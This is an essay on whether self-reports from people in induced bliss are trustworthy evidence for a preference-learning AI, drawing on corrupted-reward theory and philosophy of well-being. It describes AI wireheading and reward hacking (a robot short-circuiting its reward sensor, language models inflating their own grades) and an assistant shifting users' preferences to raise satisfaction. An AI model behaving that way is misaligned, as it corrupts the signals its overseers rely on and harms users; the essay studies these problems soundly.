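# Self-reports from people in induced bliss as a tampered feedback channel

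## Asking people in induced bliss whether it is good

Induced bliss is a strongly pleasant state produced by acting directly on the brain, with an electrode, a drug or some other means, rather than by events in a person's life. If people in this state call it wonderful, their reports seem to be the best evidence of whether it is good for them, but they may also be very weak evidence, because whatever produced the pleasure also acted on the brain they use to judge it. This matters for AI systems that infer what people value from their words and choices and then act on what they infer, because these systems have to decide how much weight to give such reports.

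An imagined case shows the difficulty. An AI has learned human preferences from records of ordinary lives, such as what people eat, whom they visit, which jobs they leave and what they complain about. Engineers have developed a way to induce permanent bliss without damaging the body or shortening life. The AI could offer it to anyone but holds back, because nobody has tried it and nothing in the AI's data shows whether people would value it. Then ten volunteers try it, and all ten say it is the best thing that ever happened to them. The AI was waiting because it had no testimony, and now it has some, all of it favorable.

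### How a preference learner works

An AI of this kind is a preference learner. It estimates what is good from human behaviour, rather than from a definition written by its designers, and acts on that estimate. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that gives every possible course of events a number, higher for better. The word "reward" came into computing from the study of animal learning, where it meant a scale of how good an action is, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

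Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) gave a general account of the inference in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the person chooses approximately well according to the reward the system is trying to find. Sometimes the options are explicit, as when somebody picks one of two plans, but often they are implied. For example, a person who switches off a robot could have let it run, so the robot should infer that what it was about to do was bad. Interpreting words takes an extra step, because a sentence has no reward of its own. The system first maps the sentence to the courses of events that fit it, then treats the speaker as having chosen those over the ones that other sentences would have described.

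In symbols, the probability that a person picks option c from a set C is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

Here r(c) is the reward of what c leads to, and β measures how closely the person's choices follow reward. Suppose one of two options is better by one unit. At β = 0 the person picks at random, so the system learns nothing from the choice. At β = 1 the person picks the better option about 73 per cent of the time, and at β = 3 about 95 per cent. The system starts with some belief about the possible reward functions, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those that made the observed choice likely.

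Today's chatbots get simpler feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Developers train a reward model on these judgments, then tune the chatbot to score well on that model. Lambert calls such data a "proxy signal", a stand-in for preferences that nobody can write as a formula.

### Why the AI holds back

In ordinary life, pleasure mostly comes with something else, such as a visit from a friend or work going well. Suppose one candidate reward function puts all its weight on the pleasure, and another puts it all on the friend and the work. Both predict nearly the same choices in every case the AI has on record. But they assign completely different values to induced bliss, which supplies the pleasure without the friend or the work.

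In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied a closely related problem, which is what a learner should do when the designer who wrote its reward did not foresee every situation. They argue that the learner should treat two reward functions as equally likely if they would lead to similar behaviour in the training environment, whichever of them the designer wrote. They tested this in Lavaland, a small grid world whose designer had considered dirt, grass and a target but not lava. A robot that took the written reward literally drove through the lava, while one that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer meant, and planned cautiously, went round it.

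A second test in the same paper is a closer analogy to induced bliss. Two sensor readings had always agreed in training, but in the test some squares looked like grass on one and like the target on the other. The literal robot went to those squares, while the cautious one went to a target on which both readings agreed. Pleasure and a life that is going well also tend to occur together, but induced bliss may give pleasure to someone whose life is not going well.

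More records of ordinary lives would not settle whether induced bliss is good. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that stated preferences do not in general identify a single reward function, although they do once the reward of some reference action is known. Comparisons show how much better one option is than another in the same set of choices, and induced bliss has never been one of those choices.

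The AI's caution is therefore sound, and it matches the advice in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that uncertain preferences should trigger conservative behaviour or human review wherever safety is at stake. But existing systems are rarely this careful about uncertainty. Reward models are highly uncertain about inputs far from their training data, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out, but this uncertainty seldom affects the system's decisions. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), an agent typically treats a trained reward model's predictions as ground truth. Such an AI might have given people the bliss at once, or refused it for ever, because of a prediction that its training data didn't support.

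Suppose the cautious AI interprets the ten volunteers' reports the same way it interprets everyone else's, so it treats "the best thing that ever happened to me" as a choice of bliss over ordinary life. For simplicity, assume that β is 1 and that bliss is either one unit better than ordinary life for everyone or one unit worse for everyone. Each satisfied report then multiplies the odds that bliss is better by about 2.7, and ten independent reports multiply them by about 22,000. An AI that started at 100 to 1 against would end at about 220 to 1 in favour. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation assumes that people in bliss choose their words by the same rule as people outside it, based on the real value of the state.

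### Wireheading and the feedback channel

A learner's feedback channel is the route by which it receives information about value. A thermostat's channel is its thermometer, and holding a match under the thermometer will shut off the heating even in a cold house. The AI's channel in this case is people, who provide information through their reports and choices.

Wireheading is stimulating the reward machinery of a person or machine directly, instead of through the things it normally tracks. The idea goes back to *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954), which found that electric current in certain regions of a rat's brain acts as a reward for whatever the rat has just done. Thompson's memoir *James Olds* (1999) reprints Olds's account of a rat that had gone 24 hours without food but stopped halfway along a passage, where the current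 came on, and never went on to the mash at the end.

A preference learner that applied the choice formula to that rat would conclude that a hungry animal values electrical brain stimulation more than food. Physicians later stimulated human brains too, and people can also talk about their choices.

In AI research, wireheading refers to systems interfering with their own reward. Everitt and Hutter, quoted in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), described learning agents as "incentivised to shortcut the reward sensor for maximum reward". *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. A wireheading agent tampers with the measurement of reward, while ordinary reward hacking leaves it intact. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that looped in place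 to collect points and never won the race. The game counted the points correctly, but points were a poor measure of racing. A better choice of reward would have fixed the boat's behaviour, whereas wireheading calls for a design in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

The ten volunteers do not quite fit either description. The intervention changes the people, not the AI's circuits, and the AI has not schemed to collect praise. But because the AI infers what is valuable from these people, whatever the bliss does to them also affects its feedback channel. Researchers have a formal model for a learner in this position, called corrupted reward.

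The AI may also start to offer bliss because of the praise, and each person who accepts then supplies another satisfied report. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the general pattern in which interaction shapes preferences and the system becomes part of the process that generates the signals it optimises.

### Two reactions to the volunteers

One reaction is that only people who have experienced induced bliss know what it is like. Before the volunteers tried it, every opinion about it was a guess. Ten people have now experienced it, and they agree that it is good. A critic without children would need more than a theory to tell ten contented parents that they are wrong about their own lives, and the critic of bliss seems to be in the same position.

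When medication lifts a patient's depression and the patient says that life is worth living again, few people would dismiss the statement because a drug had altered the patient's brain. Likewise, we need more reason to dismiss the volunteers' reports than that their pleasure came from a brain intervention. Dismissing the reports also raises a question of fairness. The AI waited because it had no testimony, so if it now sets that testimony aside, it owes the volunteers an explanation of what they could have said that it would have accepted.

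The opposite reaction is that the state may have changed the person judging it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example without electrodes. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raises it more than holding her to the diet does. She ends up eating badly and is truly content. If asked, she would sincerely say the change was good, though her earlier self might have found it horrifying.

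Their model formalizes this structure by assigning each person a "cognitive state", which includes everything that affects evaluation, such as emotions and beliefs. The same event can receive a different reward in each state. In another of their examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob currently wants never to see it, even if he were to become a believer. Once he believes, he wants always to see it, even if he were to stop believing, so no policy is best by both his current standard and his standard as a believer.

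Unlike Bob, the volunteers went in willingly. But they had agreed only to try the state, and they didn't judge it the best thing in their lives until after the bliss had begun.

The altered Bob's judgment may still count. Carroll and colleagues observe that his story can be retold, with the same mathematics, so that the influence on him seems desirable. A woman who learns to read at fifty also judges books by standards she did not have before, and nobody thinks her opinion of them is worse for it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats as unsolved the problem of how an AI should assist someone whose informed preferences change through drift, volition or transformation. A change in the judge is therefore not an objection by itself, but it becomes one if it guarantees that the person would praise the state whether or not it was good.

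### Whether the reports are evidence and whether bliss is good

An argument about the volunteers can switch from one of these questions to the other unnoticed. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be more fun than the real work. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and replied that he would therefore make sure never to take them. He could believe everything ten satisfied users told him about how the pills feel and still decline, because he values the discovery as well as the joy.

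Someone who holds that pleasure is the only good may still doubt that the reports are accurate about pleasure. In *Are wireheads happy?*, Yvain grants that people and animals receiving electrical brain stimulation look as though they are having fun and will do anything to get it back. But the brain has distinguishable circuits for wanting and liking, and Yvain infers that a wirehead might badly want the stimulation to continue without being happy. Theories of well-being disagree about what would make bliss good, but none of them settles whether the volunteers would describe it differently if it were bad.

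The bliss could be as good as the volunteers say, and their reports could still give the AI no reason to believe it. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" is correct when the tank is full, but the driver learns nothing from it. Discrediting the reports wouldn't show that the bliss is bad, either. The AI would know no more about whether the bliss is good than it did before anyone entered it, and ten people would now be in it.

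The suspicion is that the state causes the praise, whatever the state is worth.

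## What a satisfied report can be about

Before deciding whether to believe a volunteer who calls induced bliss wonderful, the AI has to identify what she is claiming. She may mean that the state feels good now, that she wants more of it, that she endorses it on reflection, or that it is better for her than the life she had before. She could be right about one of these and wrong about another.

"It feels good now" is false if she is not feeling pleasure when she says it. She may be feeling relief, excitement or a strong urge to continue, and mistaking it for pleasure. She has more authority over this claim than over anything else she might mean, because only she has the feeling.

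When a person in induced bliss says "I want more of it," her report is false if she has no inclination to continue. Other people can check the report against her choices. If she asks for more stimulation but switches it off whenever she can reach the button, they have reason to doubt her. The report can be true even if she gets no pleasure from the state, because people can want something without liking it.

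"I endorse it" means that the speaker has considered the state and judged it worth having. The report is false if she has not considered it, or if she would stop approving after some thought about facts she already knows. Nobody else can endorse the state for her, but an onlooker may notice that she cannot name anything she gave up for it.

When a person in induced bliss says "It is better for me than my former life," she is comparing her present life with one she no longer leads. Her claim is false if the old life would have gone better for her. She has no special knowledge of how long the bliss will last or what she would otherwise have done with those years, and her memory of the old life may be poor. Whether her opinion should carry more weight than her evidence gives it depends on what makes a life go well for someone, which philosophers dispute.

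### Corruption depends on the thing measured

A state's true reward is how good it is by the standard the AI should serve, and its observed reward is how good the feedback makes it look. Corruption is a mismatch between the two that depends on the state.

Suppose a volunteer in induced bliss feels pleasure of 9 out of 10 and reports a 9. If the AI's standard is pleasure, the report is accurate. If its standard is what she would endorse on reflection, and she would then give the state a 4, the report is five points too high. Suppose also that when she described a dinner with friends last year, her pleasure, her considered verdict and her report were all 7. The error then appears only in the bliss, and the AI could not detect it from reports about dinners, however many it collected.

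Her brain, her words and her honesty are the same in both cases. If an electrode produces real pleasure, it doesn't make a report of pleasure any less accurate.

### Whether people can be wrong about their own happiness

Some psychologists would accept the volunteers' word. Skidelsky's *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* quotes a textbook by Michael Argyle: "If people say they are happy then they are happy." Daniel Kahneman was a little more cautious. He thought people misremember how happy they were over a past period, but he did not think they misjudge how happy they are now.

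Skidelsky rejects the idea that people are infallible about their own happiness. He treats happiness as an emotion, and when we say that someone has an emotion, we usually mean that they tend to feel and act a certain way over time. We can say that John is happy because he took Ecstasy an hour ago, but "John is happy" normally means more than that. Skidelsky's example is Olga in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, who grieves sincerely for her dead fiancé but will soon be cheerful again. If she filled in a questionnaire while grieving, she would rate herself as unhappier than she is.

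Emotions also involve beliefs, and people can be insincere about their beliefs without noticing. Skidelsky imagines a man on a positive-thinking course who repeats that his life is getting better until he says it spontaneously and scores himself 8 out of 10, although in sober moments he admits that it isn't true. Finally, emotions show in behaviour. A person whose conduct and circumstances suggest misery may be unhappy even if she says she is happy.

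In *Affective Ignorance*, Jäger (2009) distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. Infallibility means that if you believe you are in an emotional state, you are in it. Self-intimation means that if you are in an emotional state, you believe you are in it, and if you are not, you believe you are not. He shows that self-intimation implies infallibility for anyone who never believes both a claim and its negation. For example, if such a woman is not sad, self-intimation means she believes she is not sad. Since she doesn't hold both beliefs, she doesn't mistakenly believe she is sad.

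Jäger thinks both claims are false. People often shrug when asked whether they are happy, and there is no reason to think they are always hiding something. He also borrows William Lyons's story of O'Reilly, who is so absorbed in a curriculum meeting that he doesn't realise he is furious with a colleague. The others tell him afterwards, and he is right to believe them. Haybron (2007), in *Do we know how happy we are?*, goes further and treats widespread, serious errors about our own feelings as a real possibility, partly because a mood we can't detect can still spoil an experience.

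These examples are a weak guide to induced bliss. O'Reilly missed his anger because he was attending to something else, and a background mood is easy to miss because it is faint. People are much less likely to be wrong about a strong pleasure that fills their attention. *The Elements of Well-Being* says that someone can be deluded about nearly everything else and still be right that he feels satisfied with his life. The volunteers are probably right that they feel good, unless they have confused pleasure with craving. They are less reliable about whether they have become happy people, because that depends on how they will feel and act later.

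Skidelsky thinks that people are generally reliable about their own happiness, and that in a large sample the errors of optimists and pessimists may cancel out. But he says we know this only because the reports agree with other signs. People who rate themselves as happy smile more, and self-reported happiness varies across American states with things like sunshine, commuting times and crime. He compares surveys to the first thermometers, which had to agree with the human hand most of the time before anyone could trust them to correct it.

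The volunteers' reports lack much of this support. Their ratings have risen sharply while their circumstances have stayed the same or worsened. They may well smile, but the stimulation could produce the smiles too. Averaging the ratings wouldn't help if the state pushed them all in the same direction, because the errors wouldn't cancel out.

### The hedonist's case for believing the volunteers

Hedonism about well-being holds that only pleasure is good in itself for a person, and only pain is bad in itself. A hedonist can agree that the state causes the praise but deny that this is suspicious, because the state causes the praise by causing pleasure, and the pleasure is what makes the state good. Accurate reports are normally caused by the thing they report. A burn patient cries out because the injury acted on the nerves, and no doctor discounts the cry for that reason.

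In the standard argument against hedonism, Robert Nozick imagines an experience machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you forgot that you had ever plugged in. He thought most people would refuse to spend their lives on it and concluded that there is more to life than feeling happy. If he is right, a person could be blissful, report it accurately and still be badly off.

Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, replies that the refusal shows only that we care about things besides happiness. It is a further step to say that those things make our lives go better for us. To show that the step can fail, he imagines a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that almost everyone wants to smoke for its own sake. The smokers get no pleasure from it, neglect everything else and refuse a cure. Their nearly unanimous desire does not make smoking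 good for them. (The example should also worry anyone who relies on the volunteers' desire for more, as opposed to their pleasure.)

Silverstein then explains the refusal in ways that a hedonist can accept. We may find life on the machine unattractive, or unworthy of a human being, and mistake this for its being bad for whoever lives it. He also draws on Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, who argue that our desires grow out of past happiness. Deception has usually ended in pain, while friendship and truth have usually made us happy, so we learn to want friendship and truth, and in time we want them for their own sake. These desires serve us well in ordinary life, but losing touch with reality does not hurt on the machine, so our horror of it is a poor guide to whether life there would be bad for us.

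The AI held back because its records of ordinary lives might not apply to bliss. On Silverstein's view, that worry applies instead to the outsiders who recoil from bliss, because they rely on ordinary experience where it no longer holds. The volunteers are at least describing the state they are in.

I think Silverstein shows that the experience machine does not refute hedonism. His stronger claim, that hedonism best explains why all our desires trace back to happiness, is less convincing. Parents may teach a child to be honest by praising honesty, but it doesn't follow that honesty is good only for getting praise. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, also points out that people are hurt and angry when they learn that their achievements, or other people's affection for them, were an elaborate deception. This is hard to explain unless how things really were mattered to how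 well their lives were going. An AI that doesn't know whether hedonism is true should not assume that it is false.

### How much the hedonist has shown

Even if hedonism is true, the argument supports only the claim that bliss feels good now. Silverstein notes that a person's well-being over a period is the integral of her well-being at each moment. For a hedonist this gives

W = ∫ p(t) dt,

where p(t) is her pleasure minus her pain at time t. A report made in the state gives one value of p, or a few. To say that bliss is better than her former life, we need the whole area under two curves, one for the bliss and whatever follows it, the other for the life she would otherwise have led. If bliss scored 9 for five years and then killed her, it would total 45. An ordinary life at 6 for forty years would total 240. She could truthfully say "nine" on every day of those five years.

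In the imagined case the bliss is permanent and shortens nobody's life, so a hedonist adding up the pleasure over a lifetime would probably favour it. But those facts about the bliss come from the engineers. The volunteers know how the state has felt so far, but not how long it will last or what pleasures they have missed.

The hedonist also needs the pleasure to cause the praise. If the stimulation caused the praise independently of the pleasure, the reports would not even be evidence of pleasure.

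Another difficulty is defining pleasure. Sumner finds two accounts in the classical utilitarians. Jeremy Bentham thought pleasure was a particular quality of feeling, while James Mill described a pleasure as a sensation that one likes to have prolonged. Sumner thinks the feeling and the liking can separate, and cites lobotomy patients who said they still felt pain but no longer minded it. On Mill's account, "it feels good" and "I want it to continue" are nearly the same claim, so an AI that adopts it could easily count craving as pleasure. On Bentham's account the two claims are distinct, but a person might have the feeling without caring about it.

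### What desire theories imply

Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. On the simplest version, a volunteer who sincerely wants more bliss and gets it is better off. But she may still be wrong about her life as a whole. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) says that the standard forms of the theory count a desire as fulfilled if the thing desired happens, whether or not the person feels anything. If she also wants her children to be safe and they are not, that desire is frustrated, however content she feels.

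The simple theory has trouble with a case from Derek Parfit that closely resembles induced bliss. Parfit imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and he would make sure you always had one. If each fulfilled desire adds to your well-being, you should accept, but Parfit believed few people would.

Heathwood describes several repairs, which differ on which of the volunteers' reports matter. One counts only desires that a person wants to have, so the AI would need to hear that a volunteer is glad to want the bliss. This repair seems to leave unreflective people and animals with no well-being. Parfit preferred to count only desires about one's life as a whole or some large part of it, in which case the AI would learn a lot from "I want to live like this" but very little from "I want more". A third repair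 counts only desires for things the person finds truly appealing, and ignores a bare disposition to go and get them. It would exclude the daily craving as Parfit describes it, and also a volunteer's wish for more if that wish were only such a disposition.

On another version, something is good for you if you would want it if you knew and vividly appreciated all the facts. Only the volunteers know what the bliss feels like. But they may no longer appreciate how it felt to miss a friend or finish a hard piece of work, so neither they nor their critics are fully informed.

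Desire theories also have a problem when something interferes with the desires themselves. Heathwood asks whether getting a silly gadget benefits us if subliminal advertising brainwashed us into wanting it, and notes that people who cannot get what they want sometimes stop wanting it. Bliss might satisfy a volunteer partly by removing her other desires, in which case she could truthfully say that she has everything she wants.

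### Sumner's authentic happiness

In Sumner's own theory, a person's verdict can settle how well their life is going. In his 1992 article, he says that a person's life is going well for them when they can endorse it by their own priorities. In his later book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, he adds that the endorsement must be authentic, which requires it to be informed and autonomous. When it is, the person is "sovereign over her well-being" (quoted in Petersen 2008, *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*).

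The information condition addresses cases like the businessman who dies content, unaware that his wife was unfaithful, his children were using him and his business partner was stealing from the firm. For Sumner, people know enough when further information would not change their assessment. The autonomy condition addresses people such as the "hopeless beggar", who report satisfaction only because indoctrination or exploitation has lowered their standards.

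The volunteers are in a better position than the businessman, because nobody has deceived them. They know that their pleasure comes from an intervention, not from their friends or work. If they still endorse their lives, they may well meet the information condition. Autonomy is harder to judge. A volunteer who always cared most about feeling good, and now does, is endorsing her life by her own standard. If the stimulation gave another volunteer that standard, her endorsement may not be her own in the sense Sumner requires. Both could give the same report, so the AI would have to know how each came to her values to tell them apart.

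Petersen doubts that well-being always requires accurate beliefs. He imagines a man who points a gun at you, counts to ten and walks away. The gun is a toy, and you would not have been afraid if you had known. Sumner's theory seems to imply that those ten seconds were not bad for you at the time, which is hard to believe. If terror based on a mistake is still bad while it lasts, then pleasure based on one may still be good. Petersen also objects that a fully informed person may judge the same period differently at different times, and that Sumner does not say which judgment counts.

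### The patient who asked to keep the settings

The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys faced a real case of this kind. He treats obsessive-compulsive disorder with deep brain stimulation, which delivers current to chosen parts of the brain through surgically implanted electrodes. After the operation, one young woman's compulsions had not lessened, but at one setting she suddenly felt very happy. She asked him to leave the device as it was because she finally felt well. Denys told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and he switched the device off. Maartje Schermer's *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* (2013) takes the case from an interview Denys gave to a Dutch newspaper.

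Denys would have badly misjudged the woman's compulsions if he had used "I finally feel well" to measure them, but there is no good reason to doubt it as a report of her mood. Schermer considers whether the happiness was a symptom of mania, a known side effect of stimulation in Parkinson's patients, and warns that calling it a symptom makes it easier to dismiss. The woman's request shows that she wanted the state to continue. Denys did not dispute any of this. He refused because he thought doctors should relieve suffering and not trade in happiness, so his refusal is no evidence that she was wrong.

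Schermer does not find his reason fully convincing, because some respectable definitions of health include a person's ability to reach her vital goals, and being happy could be one of them. She puts more weight on whether the happiness made the patient's life better. The stimulation caused the feeling, but nothing in the patient's circumstances gave her a reason for it. If her compulsions still kept her from work and close relationships, one could argue that she was no better off. Schermer thinks this purely objective test leaves too little room for the patient's own view, so she turns to Sumner. She argues that a patient who understood where her mood came from, and knew that her compulsions remained, would probably conclude that the mood added little to her life. Schermer therefore thinks the stimulation is unlikely to have improved the woman's well-being.

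Schermer allows an exception. Without the stimulation, the patient might be anxious, depressed and disabled by her compulsions. If the patient knew all this and still judged her life better with the device on, Schermer says, we would have to conclude that it was better.

The exception may describe the actual patient. She knew she had electrodes in her brain, and she presumably knew she still had her compulsions. Schermer's doubt rests on a prediction of what she would say after reflection, and nothing in Denys's account suggests that anybody asked her. She may have been too elated to think it over, or she may have thought it over and decided she would rather have her compulsions and be happy than have them and be unhappy.

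The stimulation might also have affected her ability to decide. Schermer finds no sign in the account that the patient was unable to understand or weigh the relevant facts, and argues that a lifted mood does not by itself make someone incompetent. A changed outlook can be a person's own if she knows how it came about and identifies with it, though people still dispute whether her approval after the change is enough. Even a competent request would not oblige a doctor to continue the stimulation, and Schermer concludes that switching the device off was probably justified.

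Symptom scores can mislead too. Denys told The Hospitalist that stimulation mainly changes mood rather than symptoms. When asked what had affected their lives most, all his patients named greater self-confidence, which his rating scales do not measure. AMJ's *Deep Brain Stimulation for OCD* describes a study of ten patients who reported better mood and more satisfaction with life, beyond what the symptom scores captured. In interviews, they also described difficulties with relationships and with living independently. Their doctors would have learned little about those difficulties from a high mood rating.

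Denys's patient made her request soon after the happiness began. Denys switched the device off, so her case cannot show whether the feeling would have lasted at that setting, or whether she would still have wanted it after a year of living with the happiness and the compulsions.

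## How a reward signal is corrupted and when this can be detected

An AI that has to estimate how good induced bliss is must rely on reports, and the state itself may distort them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) mathematically models a learner in this position. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading. A robot that tries to maximise its readings will stay in the shower and leave the house dirty.

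### The corrupt-reward decision process

The model extends the Markov decision process, which is the standard description of a learner that takes one action after another. It has these parts:

- a finite set of states s, such as being in the kitchen or being in the shower;
- a finite set of actions a;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
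- a true reward R(s) for each state, between 0 and 1;
- a corruption function C_s for each state, which turns the true reward into the reward the learner observes.

The observed reward is therefore

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

The corruption function leaves the true reward unchanged in the kitchen but returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is. The learner observes its state and the resulting reward, but not the true reward or the corruption function.

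Averaging removes ordinary noise but not corruption, since a thousand readings in the shower average exactly 1.

When the model is applied to the volunteers, the states are conditions a person can be in, such as ordinary life and induced bliss, and the observed reward is the person's report. The people move between states while the AI stays outside and collects their reports, but the mathematics is the same as long as any distortion depends on the state of the person reporting. If the stimulation makes people call bliss wonderful however good it actually is, bliss has the same corruption function as the shower.

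Everitt and colleagues judge a learner by its regret, which is the true reward it could have collected if it had known the true rewards from the start, minus the true reward it did collect.

### Two worlds with the same reports

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (Everitt et al., 2017) first proves a "no free lunch" theorem. If a learner cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

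The proof compares two worlds. Suppose that a year of bliss is really worth 0.9 and a year of ordinary life 0.6, and that everyone reports accurately. To get the second world, replace every true reward R(s) with 1 − R(s), so that bliss is worth 0.1 and ordinary life 0.4. Then replace every corruption function with one that cancels the change:

C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).

People report 0.9 for bliss and 0.6 for ordinary life in both worlds. The AI would receive the same reports in each world however long it waited, so it would act the same way in both.

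Ten years of bliss would yield 9 in the first world, the best possible total there, but only 1 in the second, where ten years of ordinary life would yield 4. Ordinary life would be the best plan in the second world but would fall 3 short of the best in the first. Five years of each would fall 1.5 short in both worlds, and no plan can guarantee a smaller shortfall, or regret. In general, let M and m be the best and worst possible totals in the first world. A plan that yields G there has a regret of M − G in the first world and G − m in the second. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m.

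Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, gives a simpler version with two buttons, exactly one of which earns a point each round. A scorekeeper tells the player whether each press earned the point. After four rounds the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started reporting the opposite of every result, and the player can't find out which by pressing more.

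The theorem applies only to a learner that cannot rule out that all human reports are inverted, which nobody seriously thinks is the case. Everitt and colleagues conclude that we have to say what kinds of corruption we consider possible. But a much smaller doubt causes the same problem for bliss. Suppose every report about ordinary life is accurate. Bliss might be worth 0.9, with the volunteers reporting it correctly, or it might be worth 0.1, with the stimulation making them report 0.9 anyway. The AI's records of ordinary life would be the same in both cases, and so would the testimony of every future volunteer. *STAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, contains a similar proof that no detector using only the scores can determine whether they are all too high by the same amount.

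### Expecting corruption is not enough

The cautious AI treats the volunteers' reports as evidence of value rather than maximising praise for its own sake. This seems like it should help. Everitt and colleagues studied a Bayesian learner of this kind, which knows that rewards may be corrupt, assigns a probability to each possible world, and tries to maximise the expected true reward.

The setup also makes the learner's task easy. The learner can get from any state to any other and stay in any of them, good states are common, and at most two states are corrupt. Even so, its average regret per step can reach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states not known to be safe. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

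Suppose six states have observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the learner settles on one, say the state with the highest observed reward. The true rewards could match the observed ones except that this state is worth 1/6 and the state that looks worst is worth 1. The learner would still observe the same rewards, so it would make the same choice and get 5/6 less than the best state offers at every step.

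A more suspicious learner might avoid the best-looking state and choose the runner-up, but it would do just as badly if the runner-up were the bad one. A learner so suspicious that it prefers the worst-looking state does badly when no rewards are corrupt.

This result concerns the worst case. A learner may do well in most worlds if it has good reason to think that inflated ratings are rare, or are usually too high by a certain amount. But it cannot get that reason from the observed rewards. For example, an AI that suspects the volunteers of exaggerating cannot tell from their reports how much they exaggerate.

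### States that people can judge only from inside

In standard reinforcement learning, the learner finds out the reward of a state only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such a state self-observing. If its observed reward is too high, no observation from another state will contradict it, and returning to the state gives the same inflated reading.

An experiment on a small grid demonstrated this. One square was worth 0.9, and a corrupt square was worth 0 but gave a reading of 1. After a million steps, a standard learning algorithm had averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of less than 0.01. It spent almost all its time on the corrupt square.

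People who defend the volunteers often say that nobody outside the state can judge it. If so, bliss is a self-observing state. The volunteers then have more authority than anyone else, but nobody can correct them if they are wrong.

Watching what the volunteers do instead of listening to them may not help either. Everitt and colleagues describe a learner that infers a person's preferences from her actions. In one state, she always appears to be trying to stay. The learner has no evidence from elsewhere to tell whether she wants to stay or it is misreading her actions in that state. The AI could face the same problem with a volunteer who keeps pressing the button for more stimulation.

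Language models give a crude example of what can happen when the one being judged also supplies the rating. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports experiments in which two small models graded their own work. When a Llama model's grade for its own summaries served as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from an outside measure, reward and quality were both about 0.20. The models inflated their grades much less when they classified film reviews, where the right answer is clearer.

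If the engineers would switch off the bliss after a bad report, a volunteer who wants more of it has a reason to praise it. The volunteer doesn't have this reason if the bliss continues whatever they say. The AI should therefore know whether the volunteers' access to the bliss depends on their answers.

### Feedback from outside the state

If the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how good it is for a robot to stand in the shower, the short circuit would not affect the answer. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback, meaning that the learner can receive information about one state while in another.

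In the formal version, a learner in state s receives an observation R̂_s(s′) of the reward of a state s′, which may differ from s. The observation is blank if s provides no information about s′. A state is corrupt if any non-blank observation made from it is wrong.

If at most q states are corrupt, the learner can work out all the true rewards as long as it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. Observations from a safe state are correct by definition. Among more than 2q observations, at most q are wrong, so the majority are correct.

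Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two states, which we can take to be ordinary life and bliss. A state is worth 1 if it is good and 0 if it is not. We write the values as a pair with ordinary life first, so (0, 1) means that ordinary life is not good and bliss is. We assume that at most one state is corrupt.

Suppose first that people report only on the state they are in. Those in ordinary life rate it 0, and those in bliss rate it 1. The true values of ordinary life and bliss could then be any of three pairs. If everyone is right, the values are (0, 1). If bliss is corrupt, neither state is good and the values are (0, 0). If ordinary life is corrupt, people underrate it, and both states are good, with values (1, 1). The AI can rule out only (1, 0), because then both groups would be wrong.

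This rules out the view that a critic of bliss is likely to hold, that ordinary life is good and bliss is not, but only because the people in the example were dissatisfied with ordinary life. If they had rated ordinary life 1, their rating would have ruled out (0, 0) instead of the critic's view.

Suppose that people in each state report on both states, and everyone rates ordinary life 0 and bliss 1. If at most one state is corrupt, the AI can conclude that bliss is good and ordinary life is not, because any other true values would mean that both groups were wrong. But both groups could be wrong if an advertising campaign had persuaded people in ordinary life that bliss was wonderful.

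### When the two sides disagree

People in ordinary life and people in bliss are more likely to disagree. Those in ordinary life might report (1, 0) and those in bliss (0, 1). One group must be wrong, and by assumption only one is, but the AI can't tell which. The table compares the three cases, with a dash where people give no report.

| Reports from ordinary life | Reports from bliss | What may be true |
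|---|---|---|
| (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) |

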